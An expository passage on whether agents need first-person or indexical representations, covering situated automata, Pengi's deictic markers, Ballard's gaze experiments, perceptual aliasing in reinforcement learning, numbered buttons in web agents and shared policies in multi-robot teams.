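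It is weak evidence, though. Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't describe the tasks. The setting also makes the model skip any reasoning before the call and removes its choice about whether to use a tool, where a thought like "I'll check" might matter most. The system prompt still addresses the model as "you". Several newer Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reject the setting. Most importantly, the test removes a whole sentence, so it can't isolate the effect of the word "I".

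Experiments on role prompts face a similar difficulty. Suppose agents do better when the prompt includes "You are an experienced database administrator". The improvement could come from the word "you" or from the information the sentence gives about the task's subject and the expected standard of work. If the sentence makes no difference, the rest of the prompt may already have provided enough information. Comparing one role with another doesn't help, because both sentences contain "you".

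To isolate grammatical person, an experimenter would have to keep the facts the same and change only how the prompt refers to the agent:

- "You look after server B. Delete its old logs."
- "The assistant looks after server B. The assistant should delete its old logs."
- "Server B needs maintenance. Old logs: delete."

She would then count how often each version led to the right call. She would need many trials because, as Perrier and Bennett also observe, the same prompt can produce different outputs. They add that small changes in wording can have large effects, so she would need several paraphrases of each version, or she might mistake a quirk of one sentence for an effect of the pronoun. A model trained mostly on prompts with "you" may also do worse with "the assistant" only because the wording is unfamiliar, so a fair test would include a copy trained on third-person prompts.

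If all three versions worked equally well, the result would count against the view that agents need first-person or second-person words in their input. Its implications for beliefs would be less clear, because a model might have learned to treat "the assistant" as its own name, which would fit Millikan's account, or it might turn every version into the same internal state. The version that mentions no agent is the most useful because it gives the model no word for itself, but the experimenter would still have to look inside the network to see whether the model had supplied its own.

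Models need some skill with indexicals to understand what people write to them. In OpenAI's horoscope example, the customer writes "What is my horoscope? I am an Aquarius." Normally the model has to work out that "my" and "I" refer to the customer. This is a skill in interpreting other people's words, and Millikan never denied that public language contains indexicals. In this example, even if the model took itself to be the Aquarius, it would call the same tool with the same star sign, and the customer would get the same horoscope.

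## Situated automata: knowledge without internal statements

Language models constantly read and write first-person sentences, so it is hard to tell whether those sentences affect what the models do. In the 1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling of SRI International, a research institute in California, developed a way of programming robots whose control circuits contained no sentences. The researchers could still state exactly what such a robot knew at a given moment, because they had redefined knowledge for machines.

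In *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) describes the usual view in AI at the time, that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. On this view, a robot that knew it was near a wall might store `near(robot, wall)`, which includes a term for the robot. Rosenschein instead proposed looking at how the machine's state varies with the state of its surroundings. People use logic to describe this relation, but the machine doesn't have to contain any logical sentences.

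### What a state carries

*Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1990) defines what it means for a variable x in a machine to carry the information that p. The variable might be a wire, a register or the whole memory.

K(x, p) holds in situation s if and only if p is true in every possible situation where x has the same value as in s.

"Possible" here means consistent with the laws of nature and with the way the machine and its environment work.

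Suppose a robot shuttles along an empty corridor with a wall at each end. It has one bit of memory and a bump sensor that reads 1 when either end of the robot touches a wall and 0 otherwise. It starts between the walls with the bit at 0. At each tick of its clock, its circuit flips the bit if the sensor reads 1. The motors then drive the robot east if the bit is 0 and west if it is 1. One tick is long enough for the robot to get clear of a wall.

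| Sensor | Bit | What the two carry together | New bit | Motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The robot is on its way to the east wall | 0 | East |
| 1 | 0 | The robot is at the east wall | 1 | West |
| 0 | 1 | The robot is on its way to the west wall | 1 | West |
| 1 | 1 | The robot is at the west wall | 0 | East |

A sensor reading of 1 carries only the information that the robot is at one of the two walls, and a bit value of 0 carries only the information that the robot is at the east wall or on its way there. Together they carry the information that the robot is at the east wall, because the two values can occur together only there.

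The information that a sensor reading of 1 with the bit at 0 carries depends on facts outside the circuit. If somebody might leave a chair in the corridor, the robot might bump into it with the bit at 0. The two values would then no longer carry the information that the robot is at the east wall, even on days when there was no chair. If an engineer reversed the motors, the robot would set off westwards, and the same values would mean that it was at the west wall.

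A paper by Rosenschein, reprinted in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's (1990) *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, gives a general method for designing such circuits. The designer first decides what each value of the memory should mean. The rule for updating the memory is then:

new value = R(S(M_in(input) ∩ M_mem(old value)))

Each M converts a value into the proposition it stands for. S converts a proposition into the strongest one that must be true a tick later, and R converts the result into a value that represents it. For the robot at the east wall, the input and the old bit give "the robot is at the east wall". Since the motors will now drive it west, S gives "the robot is on its way to the west wall", which R converts into 1. Rosenschein proves by induction that if the first value is true and the inputs are reliable, every later value will be true. The designer does this reasoning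 once, in advance, so the circuit only has to flip a bit.

### Rex, Ruler and Gapps

Nobody could work out such a circuit by hand for a complicated robot, so Rosenschein and Kaelbling built tools to do it. Their 1986 paper, *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, introduced Rex, a language for describing digital circuits made of gates and delays. A Rex circuit produces an output on every cycle, in a fixed time. They later built two more languages on Rex. Ruler turns rules about the environment into a circuit that tracks the environment, and Gapps turns goals into a circuit that chooses actions.

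Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, explains how the Gapps compiler turns goals into a circuit, handling all symbols before the robot starts. A goal can be to perform an action, to achieve a condition or to maintain one. The programmer supplies a main goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. For example, one rule reduces the goal of being at a place to moving towards it if the robot is facing it, and otherwise to facing it. The compiler applies the rules until it reaches outputs such as a speed for the left wheel. This produces a list of conditions paired with actions, and the circuit performs the first action whose condition is true. To combine two goals, the compiler merges each entry for one with each entry for the other, adding a test where their outputs might conflict.

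Kaelbling illustrates the behaviour this can produce with an imagined robot that can push blocks and talk. Its goals, in order of priority, are to avoid crashing, get a block into a certain room and avoid bothering people. It normally pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so it gives up the least important goal and asks a person to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot starts pushing again. The programmer doesn't need to write a special rule for corners, and the robot doesn't do any planning.

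Rosenschein and Kaelbling's group used these tools on SRI's mobile robot, which had to respond quickly even though its basic movements had unpredictable results. Kaelbling reports that Gapps was very useful for the robot's navigation programs, and Rex updated the robot's state many times a second. However, she gives no success rates, and Rosenschein had tried Ruler only on small examples, so it is unclear how well the method would have handled harder tasks. Kaelbling later wrote in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* that the theory also identifies cases where symbolic representations are preferable.

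Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was arguing against stored models of the world at the same time. Most robots then used their sensors to build a central model, planned with the model and carried out the plan. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985) instead divides the work by task, with separate layers for tasks such as avoiding objects, wandering and exploring. Each layer connects sensors to motors for its own purpose, so the robot can avoid an obstacle without first using a central model to identify it. Kaelbling and Rosenschein thought this encouraged programmers to write very specific behaviours that could not easily be recombined. *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) agrees with Brooks that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argues that there are limits to what a creature without concepts can do. Brooks's argument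 is about how to build robots, and his robots still carry information in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's sense, because when a robot's sonar detects an obstacle ahead, the robot's state varies with the obstacle's position whether or not it has a map.

### Where the self went

Suppose a designer wants a robot to stop whenever an obstacle is within a metre of it. The finished circuit might have a single wire that carries a 1 when an obstacle is that close. The designer's description of this condition mentions the robot, but no part of the wire stands for it. Kaelbling's rules often leave the robot out even before compilation. For example, the goal of being at a place has a term for the place but no term for the robot. In another of her examples, one program produces an arrow pointing towards the robot's destination, another produces an arrow pointing away from the nearest obstacle, and the robot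 moves in the average direction. Both arrows start at the robot, so neither program has to specify the robot's position.

A machine can also carry information about other things without representing them. One of Rosenschein's examples is a memory location that stores a minimum age for someone called Fred. If it contains a valid 14, it carries the information that Fred is at least 14, though nothing in it stands for Fred. Rosenschein explains that this works because the designer settles whom the number concerns when building the circuit. If the machine had to determine while running whether the number was about Fred or Sam, its values would have to distinguish the two. Likewise, the corridor robot needs no symbol for itself because its sensor and motors always belong to the same robot. A controller that might be connected to any of several robots would need values that distinguish them.

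Time works differently, because the designer can't settle in advance what time it will be. Lewis treated propositions as sets of possible worlds, but Rosenschein treats them as sets of pairs of a possible world history and a time. "The robot is at the east wall" can therefore be true at one tick and false at the next. Kaelbling and Rosenschein call "it is raining now" an indexical statement, and allow such statements to be goals. Nothing in the circuit has to stand for the present, since each value concerns the tick at which it occurs. Under one of Kaelbling's rules, a robot that has to be in a room by a certain time takes the first step of its plan if it has one. If it has no plan, it drives towards the room when time is running out and otherwise waits. The circuit checks on every cycle whether time is running out, so it never has to make the discovery that got Perry's professor out of his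 chair. Morgan could still say that the signal for "time is running out" is a temporal indexical, since it concerns the moment at which it occurs.

A defender of the indexical claim could make a similar point about the robot. If an engineer puts an identical robot in another corridor, the same two values will carry information about a different robot. The rule that connects the values with whichever robot contains them resembles one of Kaplan's characters, and changing the bit changes what the robot does. On Millikan's definition this isn't enough for an indexical, because no part of the circuit uses the context to work out which robot the values concern. (Some theories of belief would credit the circuit with first-person beliefs anyway.)

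### Is carrying information enough for belief?

A robot built with Gapps needs no representation of itself, unlike Robbie, whose map included a label for Robbie. Engineers have built such robots, and if one acts, it is a counterexample to both the self-representation claim and the indexical claim. But Cappelen and Dever explain actions by beliefs and desires, so someone has to show that the robot has both.

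Carrying information is a very cheap way to have a belief. Anything true in every possible situation is true in every situation where the bit is 0, so the bit carries every theorem of mathematics. It also carries every consequence of whatever else it carries. Kaelbling and Rosenschein present this as a formal property of their definition:

K(x, p → q) → (K(x, p) → K(x, q))

Philosophers call this problem logical omniscience, and Seel (1991), in *The 'Logical Omniscience' of Reactive Systems*, points out that it takes a new form for machines that do no reasoning. The problem for a system that stores sentences is that it couldn't derive all their consequences. The corridor robot derives nothing, yet it still counts as knowing every consequence of what it knows.

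Rosenschein and Kaelbling show that this definition satisfies S5, a standard logic of knowledge in which anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. This holds even for the bit, because whether x carries the information that p depends only on the value of x. If x carries that information now, it does so in every situation where it has the same value, so x also carries the information that it carries p. Even a bump sensor meets this condition, so meeting it shouldn't count as self-knowledge.

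Beliefs can be false, but nothing can carry the information that p unless p is true. François might be wrong that he is about to be shot, and the impersonal explanation of why he ducked would be just as good. If a chair makes the corridor robot turn round early, the definition doesn't let us say that the robot mistook the chair for the wall, because if a chair was possible, the robot's state never carried the information that it had reached the wall. Rosenschein and Michal Irani also developed a probabilistic version of the theory, in which a state can make something highly likely without guaranteeing it. We could instead call the state false because the designer meant it to stand for the wall, but then it gets its content from the designer's intention, much as a harness gets its function from a programmer.

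Desires are also easy to have on this account. Kaelbling and Rosenschein say that a machine has p as a goal if it carries the information that p implies one fixed overall goal, which they call Nirvana. They note that a contradiction therefore always counts as a goal, since it implies everything. But p also counts as a goal whenever the machine carries the information that p is false. At the east wall, for example, the corridor robot carries the information that it isn't at the west wall. "If the robot is at the west wall, Nirvana holds" is then true in every situation compatible with the robot's information, because its first half is false in all of them. So being at the west wall counts as one of the robot's goals at that moment, and so does being at the bottom of the sea. Kaelbling and Rosenschein say they are interested only in non-trivial goals, but they need a further condition to pick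 those out.

The definition therefore can't establish by itself that the robots act on beliefs and desires, though this doesn't damage the theory as a method of design, which was its main purpose. We could count only information that the machine uses to control its behaviour. This would exclude the theorems, but a thermostat would still qualify. We could also require that the machine be able to use the same information for different goals, as a person can use the belief that it is raining to stay dry or to water the garden.

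The corridor robot fails this stricter test because its bit serves only one purpose. A robot that takes orders does better. Kaelbling describes rules that give a robot the permanent goal of following orders, so that it drives to a given place when told to and stops when told to stop. It could then use what it detects about its position to reach one room in the morning and another in the afternoon. Kaelbling and Rosenschein favour designs like this, in which the part that gathers information serves many purposes. They add that the division between gathering information and acting on it may exist only in the designer's description, so one would have to examine the finished circuit to see whether the division was there.

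If it was, the robot would be a fairly good, though simple, case of impersonal action. It would have changing goals and information that served more than one goal, and it could carry out "go to the office" without representing who was to go. It would also treat every command it detected as meant for it. In a room where people were giving orders to several robots, it would need a way to ignore the commands meant for the others.

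## Deictic representation: Pengi, Ballard and agents that learn

Rosenschein and Kaelbling did not have to represent the robot in its own circuit because its sensors and motors always belonged to the same machine. The objects around a robot are harder to handle because a designer cannot know in advance which block it will be pushing at a given moment. The designer could give every block a permanent name, but then the robot would have to keep track of which block had which name. Philip Agre and David Chapman of MIT instead had a program identify things by their relation to the agent and their role in its current projects. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls this deictic representation. He thought an agent rarely benefits from knowing whether a thing is the same one it met before, and that finding out is usually too hard to be worthwhile.

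### How Pengi picks a move

Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) presents a program that plays the video game Pengo. Spector's *Situated Activity* quotes their account of the rules. The player uses a joystick to move a penguin around a flat maze of ice blocks. Bees chase the penguin and kill it if they get close. Both the penguin and the bees can kick a block, which then slides and kills any bee or penguin it hits.

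Agre and Chapman argued against the idea that organised behaviour comes from following plans. Agre traces this idea to a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who thought a plan was essentially the same as a computer program. He and Chapman thought people mostly improvise, deciding again at each moment what to do next. Pengi therefore has no explicit model of the maze and does not plan ahead. Its visual system keeps markers on a few objects and passes information about them to a network of logic gates, which selects a move.

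Suppose the penguin is standing beside an ice block and a bee is approaching from the other side. A simplified version of one decision goes like this:

1. The visual system puts one marker on the nearest bee and another on the block.
2. It checks whether the penguin, the block and the bee are in a straight line with nothing else in the way. They are, so the bee now counts as "the-bee-on-the-other-side-of-this-block-next-to-me".
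3. Two rules apply. A bee nearby is a reason to run away, and a bee lined up behind a block is a reason to kick the block. The second rule has priority, so the network suppresses the first.
4. The penguin kicks, and the block slides into the bee.

If the bee had stepped aside just before the kick, the check in the second step would have failed and the penguin would have run. Pengi would have had no plan to abandon. Spector gives another example with two rules: run away when something is chasing you, and kick through any wall you run into. A penguin that follows them will run, kick and run again for as long as the chase lasts, although repetition isn't part of either rule.

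### The "I'm" in "the-block-I'm-pushing"

Pengi's programmers gave its entities names such as "the-block-I'm-pushing" and "the-corridor-I'm-running-along". The hyphens show that the program treats each name as a single unit. A programmer needs the word "I'm" to understand which block "the-block-I'm-pushing" picks out, but the program has no separate part for "I'm" that someone could replace to get "the-block-she's-pushing". The label is like the bee's dance, which has no part that stands for the hive. Prosser would call such a label first-person redundant.

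Agre calls such representations indexical, and they are in Kaplan's sense, because a fixed rule picks out a different block whenever the penguin starts pushing a different one. They don't meet Millikan's stricter definition, since the network just responds to the marker.

But Pengi views the maze from above, so the penguin is one more figure on the screen. To judge whether a bee is close, the program has to locate both the bee and the penguin. If it uses a marker that always follows the penguin, that marker does stand for the body the program controls, much as the label R stood for Robbie on Robbie's map. The marker would work as a name and wouldn't need an indexical rule. A program that viewed the maze through a camera on the penguin's head could do without the marker, because it would already measure every distance from the penguin.

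### Gaze as a pointer

Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997), in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, argue that people use their eyes in roughly the way Pengi uses its markers. They explain the advantage with an imaginary computer game in which bees chase a penguin. The program's memory has an entry for "the-bee-chasing-me" that holds an address. If the address is 0011, the program finds bee A's weight, speed and number of stripes there. When bee B takes the lead, the program changes the address to 1000, where bee B's details begin. The entry now refers to bee B, and the program has changed only one memory cell instead of copying all of bee B's details into a space reserved for the leading bee.

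Ballard and colleagues compare moving one's gaze to changing that address. People move their eyes about three times a second, and each time the object they look at becomes available for whatever they are doing. They can reach for it without first working out its position in the room.

To test this idea, they asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen as fast as they could. The screen showed the pattern, a supply of loose blocks and a space for building the copy. The colours were random, so it was hard to remember several blocks as a single shape. The researchers recorded each person's eye movements while they moved the blocks with a mouse.

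Someone who memorised the pattern two blocks at a time would have needed only four looks at it, but some people looked as many as 18 times. They often looked once before picking up a block, presumably to get its colour, and again before putting it down, to get its position. The researchers sorted the sequences by what the person seemed to have remembered from earlier looks.

| Where the person looked | What he or she already remembered | Time per block |
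|---|---|---|
| Pattern, supply, pattern, copy | Nothing | 3 seconds |
| Supply, pattern, copy | Colour | 2.5 seconds |
| Pattern, supply, copy | Position | 2 seconds |
| Supply, copy | Colour and position | 1.5 seconds |

All seven people used the slowest sequence most often, although they were told to be quick. They normally used the fastest only for the last block or two. Ballard and colleagues conclude that holding information in memory takes people more effort than looking again. When they placed the pattern and the copy 70 degrees apart, so that each look took more effort, people looked at the pattern 1.0 times per block instead of 1.3.

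When all the blocks were the same colour, the number of looks at the pattern fell to 0.7 per block, although the hands were no faster. This suggests that people weren't looking just because their eyes had time to spare while their hands caught up, either. In a further experiment with three people, the researchers changed the colour of a block in the pattern while the person's eyes were moving towards it. Changing the colour of the next block to be copied lengthened the time spent looking at the pattern by only 50 milliseconds if the person hadn't yet picked up a block, but by 129 milliseconds if they were already holding one. People usually didn't notice the change, but they seemed to have kept the colour in mind only once they needed it.

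*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed critics' replies alongside the article. *Are multiple fixations necessarily deictic?* (1997) suggests that people looked so often because the task was unfamiliar. That is probably not the full explanation, because people looked much less when the blocks were all one colour, and that task was no more familiar. Practice might still reduce the number of looks. *Deictic codes, embodiment of cognition, and the real world* (1997) objects that the experiments leave out meaning, purpose and learning, so the theory may not apply to thought in general. Copying coloured blocks is a narrow task, and the results are most convincing for work in which everything a person needs stays in view.

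The first of these replies also points out that a brain without a body could use deictic strategies. This makes the idea easier to apply to software, which can have pointers without eyes. The experiment shows that a person can do much of the block-copying task by pointing at things, without a lasting mental name for each block. It can't show whether people need first-person beliefs to do the task, because everyone who took part presumably had such beliefs.

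Ballard's group also used pointing to split a task between a person who made the decisions and a robot that carried out the movements. A human operator helped a robot hand open a door by making three hand signs that meant roughly "go that way", "grasp like this" and "stop". The robot reached along the line of the operator's pointing hand, wherever that line lay in the room. The operator was in control for only 22 per cent of the time, and the robot's own routines controlled it for the rest.

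### When different situations look the same

Agre and Chapman's program didn't learn how to play. A program that has to learn which object to mark faces a further problem, which Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, call perceptual aliasing. A program that attends to only a few objects may receive the same input in situations that call for different actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forwards. Whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, but its camera image is the same either way.

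Whitehead and Ballard show that aliasing can prevent learning even when the aliased situations call for the same action. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. The program estimates the value of each situation from the reward it can expect, giving less weight to rewards that are more steps away.

In their example, an agent moves left or right along a row of places numbered 0 to 6, with a goal just to the right of place 6. Reaching the goal earns 5,000 points, and each extra step multiplies the value by 0.8, so place 5 is worth 4,000 and place 2 is worth 2,048. Going right is always best, but places 2 and 5 look identical to the agent.

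Suppose that the agent starts by always going right, so it visits each of these two places equally often, and let *v* be the single value it learns for both. It values place 4 at 0.8*v*, because place 4 leads to place 5, and place 3 at 0.64*v*. The shared value then settles where it equals the average of what follows from the two places:

v = ½(0.8 × 0.64v + 4,000), so v ≈ 2,688

At place 3, the agent can go right to place 4, which it now values at about 2,150, or left to a place that it values at about 2,688. It goes left and arrives at place 2, although the high value came mostly from place 5. Once it stops reaching place 5, the estimate falls and the agent goes right again, which brings the error back. Whitehead and Ballard found that such a system keeps switching between policies and never settles on the best one.

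To get round this, they wrote a program that looks around before it acts. They tested it on picking up a green block after removing any blocks on top. It had two markers, one for directing its hand and one just for looking. Before each move, it shifted the second marker four times, then acted on the resulting view with the highest estimated value. If that estimate turned out to be too high, the program reset it to zero. In a completely predictable world, the program will eventually stop overestimating a view that always stands for equivalent situations, but it will keep overestimating an ambiguous one.

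The program attempted 1,000 piles of four blocks, and gave up on a pile after 30 moves. At first it failed almost every time, but by the end of a typical run it failed on fewer than 5 per cent of all piles and about 10 per cent of piles in which three blocks covered the green one. It learned to look at the green block, because its input then showed how many blocks were on top of it. Over 200 runs, it settled at an average of just under 12 moves per pile, about a quarter more than necessary. It did nearly as well when the researchers added up to 20 irrelevant blocks, which shows the advantage of ignoring most of the world.

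The method needs at least one unambiguous view of each situation, which some tasks don't provide. Matthew Ginsberg, an AI researcher who criticised Pengi and similar systems, proposed the task of stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman's defence of Pengi against Ginsberg, showed that a program could be built to do this with only four markers. But Whitehead and Ballard's program couldn't have learned the task with four markers, because seeing four letters in the right places doesn't show that all nine are. A programmer can design steps that never need the missing information, but a learner first has to discover those steps.

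### The experiment that went wrong

Whitehead and Ballard had designed their program's inputs, actions and learning method to suit markers. Finney, Gardiol and Oates tested whether markers would help ordinary learning methods. *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (2013) describes their experiments, which they first published with Kaelbling in 2002. The task was again to uncover and pick up a green block. One agent had an arbitrary name for every block and could see the whole table. Two deictic agents each had a focus, which picked out the block they were looking at, and one extra marker. One received details of only the block in focus, and the other of both marked blocks.

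One deictic agent had 512 possible inputs and the other had 4,096, however many blocks there were. The agent with names had roughly 10 billion in the smaller of two test worlds and 3 trillion in the larger, although many of these could never occur. The researchers expected the deictic agents to learn faster, especially in the larger world, because anything they learned about the block in focus would apply to every block.

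When the agents used neural networks, the agent with names learned better than the deictic agents in the smaller world, and the deictic agents fell further behind in the larger one. The researchers then tried a method that builds a decision tree, adding a branch whenever a further detail seems to predict reward. The deictic agents learned faster at first, but their trees grew until they reached a limit set to save memory, and the agents never fully learned the task. The agent with names made no progress with this method.

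One cause was that the deictic agents easily lost their place. A learner has to try actions at random, and any random movement of the focus changed what "pick up" would do next. To test this, the researchers changed "pick up" so that it took the top block of whichever stack the agent was looking at, and removed the actions that moved the markers to the focus and back. On average, the deictic agents then learned as fast as the agent with names in the smaller world and slightly faster in the larger one. The mechanism that carried out the agent's actions now did part of the job of finding the right block, as Stobs's assistants do when they find him a beer. But that mechanism was now suited to one task and would have been less useful for others.

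A second cause was more fundamental. Suppose an agent is looking at a red block and can't tell whether it is on top of the green one. If the agent has just looked up from the green block, it can work out the answer from its recent history. If it was looking at the table just before, it can't, because the red block may still cover the green one or may already be out of the way. A longer record doesn't solve the problem for every sequence of actions. An agent could avoid the confusing sequences if it knew how to do the task, but to learn the task it needs to tell the situations apart.

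The agent with names didn't learn the best policy either, because it had to relearn the same thing for each way of assigning names to the blocks. Finney and colleagues instead suggested giving agents a way to represent relations between objects, perhaps with deictic expressions to pick out particular objects.

Neither kind of agent had a name for itself. When the agent with names for blocks issued a command to pick up block 3, the mechanism moved its only hand. This agent's successes are evidence that a system can learn a task without identifying objects by their relation to itself. The agents with deictic labels didn't have to distinguish every block, but it was harder for them to determine which block they had in focus.

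### Numbered buttons on a web page

Many language model agents that use websites work from a numbered list of the buttons, links and text boxes on a page. The harness makes the list and keeps a table connecting each number with the real element. When the model asks to click a number, the harness looks it up and clicks. For an email inbox, part of the list might look like this (an invented example):

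```
[11] button "Archive"   Anna: Lunch?
[12] button "Delete"    Anna: Lunch?
[13] button "Archive"   Ben: Invoice
[14] button "Delete"    Ben: Invoice
```

If the model issues a click on 12, Anna's message disappears. The number works much like the memory address in the bee game, since whoever controls the table can change what the number refers to without changing the number. But "12" doesn't describe the button's role, so it is more like a name that lasts only until the next list than like "the-block-I'm-pushing". As with other tool calls, the request contains no reference to the agent, and the browser's login determines whose inbox the click affects.

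Suppose a message from Carla arrives at the top of the inbox after the model has read the list but before the harness clicks. If the harness makes a new list and applies the old number to it, it deletes Carla's message. If it has kept a link to the original button, it still deletes Anna's. But the website may have replaced all the buttons when it redrew the page, in which case the harness returns an error and the model has to ask for a new list. This takes a little time but avoids a wrong click that might delete somebody's email. As a precaution, the harness can give each list its own identifier and reject any request that uses a number from an old list.

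Agents that work from screenshots have the same problem with positions. If the model outputs a click 400 pixels from the left and 220 from the top, and a banner pushes the page down before the harness executes it, the click lands on something else, even if the model identified the right button in the screenshot.

A harness can also let the model describe the element to click, such as "the Delete button for Anna's message about lunch", and search for a match just before clicking. This is closer to Agre's idea of identifying a thing by its role, and the description still fits after Carla's message moves everything down. It fails if Anna has sent two messages with the same subject, much as "the red block" fails when there are two red blocks.

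Taking a new list before every click resembles how most people copied blocks, looking again instead of trusting their memory. It protects the agent against pages that have changed, but not against aliasing. A form may look identical before and after someone saves it, so a model that sees only the current page can't tell whether it still has to click "Save". The earlier messages normally show whether it has already done so. A language model can often use them from the start, whereas Finney and colleagues' agents had to learn what their history meant. If the harness drops those messages to save space, the model may submit the same order twice.

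## When one policy must be told which agent it is

Perceptual aliasing can also arise between agents when one policy, a function from an agent's observations to its outputs, controls a team of robots. Two robots that supply the same input get the same output, apart from any randomness, even if that output is right for only one of them.

### When one output is enough

The derivation of the following condition is this report's own. Suppose a policy must make a single choice, and its input doesn't reveal which of several agents it is serving. Number the agents it could be serving 1, 2 and so on. Let p₁ be the probability that it is serving agent 1, u₁(a) the payoff if agent 1 carries out the output a, and m₁ the highest payoff that any output would bring for agent 1. Define the same quantities for the other agents. For now, assume that each agent's payoff depends only on its own output.

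A policy that knew which agent it was serving could earn m₁ with agent 1, m₂ with agent 2 and so on. A policy that doesn't know has to give them all the same output, so on average it falls short by:

loss(a) = p₁[m₁ − u₁(a)] + p₂[m₂ − u₂(a)] + …

No bracket can be negative, because no output does better than the best one. So the loss is zero only if every bracket is zero, meaning that a is best for every agent. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected loss is then an average of the losses from the outputs the policy might choose. The policy therefore has zero loss exactly when some output is best for all the agents it might be serving.

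Telling the policy which agent it is serving can improve its average score by at most the smallest loss possible without this information, which may be very little. If the right output scores 1 and the wrong one 0, and the policy serves one robot nine times out of ten, always choosing that robot's best output loses at most 0.1 on average.

### Two robots facing each other

Robot A stands at the west end of a corridor facing east, and robot B stands at the east end facing west. The corridor looks the same from both ends. Half the time A has to drive to a charger in the middle, and the other half B does. One policy controls whichever robot is going. Moving towards the charger earns 1 and any other move earns 0.

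| Coordinates | Command | Payoff for A | Payoff for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room's | Go east | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The room's | Go west | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The robot's own | Go forward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot's own | Go backward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If commands are in room coordinates, no command is best for both robots, so the policy can't do better than 0.5. Switching to each robot's own coordinates makes "go forward" best for both, though the policy has learned nothing new about which robot it is serving. The same command moves A east and B west because their wheels point in opposite directions. The change is in how commands are turned into movement, like setting up the harness on server A to turn a request about server B into an alert.

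An engineer who has to keep the room coordinates can instead use perception to distinguish the two cases. If she paints the east wall red, A will see red ahead and B won't, and the policy's output can depend on that difference. Or she can add a self-identifier to the input, such as 1 for A and 2 for B. Either way, each input could come from fewer agents. The identifier doesn't have to be unique. With a hundred robots, half at each end, a single bit would be enough.

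Absolute directions are sometimes better than directions relative to the robot. If both robots had to leave by a door in the east wall, "go east" would suit both, but "go forward" would send B the wrong way. In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, Lespérance and Levesque use a formal theory of knowledge to argue that a robot can act on an object if it knows the object's relative position, even if it doesn't know the absolute position. This is true of the charger. In another of their examples, a robot navigating by map has to connect its knowledge of relative and absolute positions.

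Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built both kinds of input for a simulated monkey that had to learn to take food only when a dominant monkey couldn't see it. In room coordinates, the network received the monkey's own position on a grid, the compass direction it faced, and the same details for the other monkey. In the monkey's own coordinates, the researchers left out its position and direction, because it was always at the same point in its own view and facing forward. But the grid had to grow from 11 by 11 to 11 by 21, because a world 11 squares wide could lie entirely to the monkey's left or entirely to its right.

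### Finding out by trying

The condition covers a single choice. Over many steps, a policy can sometimes find out which agent it is serving by acting and observing the result. Suppose each robot starts with its back to the end wall, three metres from the charger, and moves one metre per step. A policy that uses room coordinates and has no identifier can follow the rule "go east, but if you hit a wall, go west from then on". A arrives after three steps. B wastes a step against the wall and arrives after four, so the average is 3.5 steps instead of 3. The rule requires one bit of memory, as does a corridor robot in the style of Rosenschein and Kaelbling. If there were a staircase behind B instead of a wall, the first guess could do far more harm than adding half a step to the average.

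*Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) describes a shared network that did something similar without an identifier. It controlled two simulated robots, one heavier than the other. The team received more reward when its faster robot moved quickly and the two used little energy, so the heavy robot should stay still. From a standstill, the network made both robots push, but the lighter one gained speed faster, and the network then used the difference in speed to distinguish them. When the researchers added errors to the measured speeds, the heavy robot sometimes moved.

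Trying things out doesn't help a shared policy tell which agent it is controlling if the relevant difference between the agents never affects its input. In another of Bettini and colleagues' tests, a rigid bar connected a large robot to a small one, and the pair had to pass through two gaps of different widths. The robots' sizes didn't affect their observations. The shared network never got them through, but two separately trained networks learned to send each robot through the right gap.

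Training may not teach a policy to find out which agent it controls, even when it could. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) tested this with simple video games in which 124 people had to discover which of several figures they controlled. The people were nearly optimal, while well-known reinforcement learning programs that can master much more complicated games were far from optimal.

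### When the agents have to differ

In many tasks, what one agent should do depends on what the others do. In these tasks, the condition applies to combinations of outputs. If agents with identical inputs share a policy and make any random choices independently, they can always achieve the best result exactly when some best combination has every agent choosing the same output. This is because if the policy sometimes chooses a, there is some chance that every agent chooses a, so the policy can be perfect only if that combination is one of the best.

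In the simplest case where sharing a policy fails, two players each choose 0 or 1, and they earn 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a shared policy can't solve this game. If each player chooses 0 with probability α, their choices differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is never more than 0.5. Two separate policies can earn 1 every time, since one can always choose 0 and the other 1.

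Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the game to any even number of agents, n. The team earns 1 only if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round. Let q be the probability that the shared policy chooses 1. Each of the two winning combinations has n/2 ones and n/2 zeros, so the chance of winning is:

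2 × [q(1 − q)]^(n/2)

The score is highest when q = ½, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. With two agents it is 2/4, or one half, as in the simpler game. With ten agents it is 2/1,024, or about one in 500. Giving each agent a single bit that identifies which half it belongs to would raise the score to 1.

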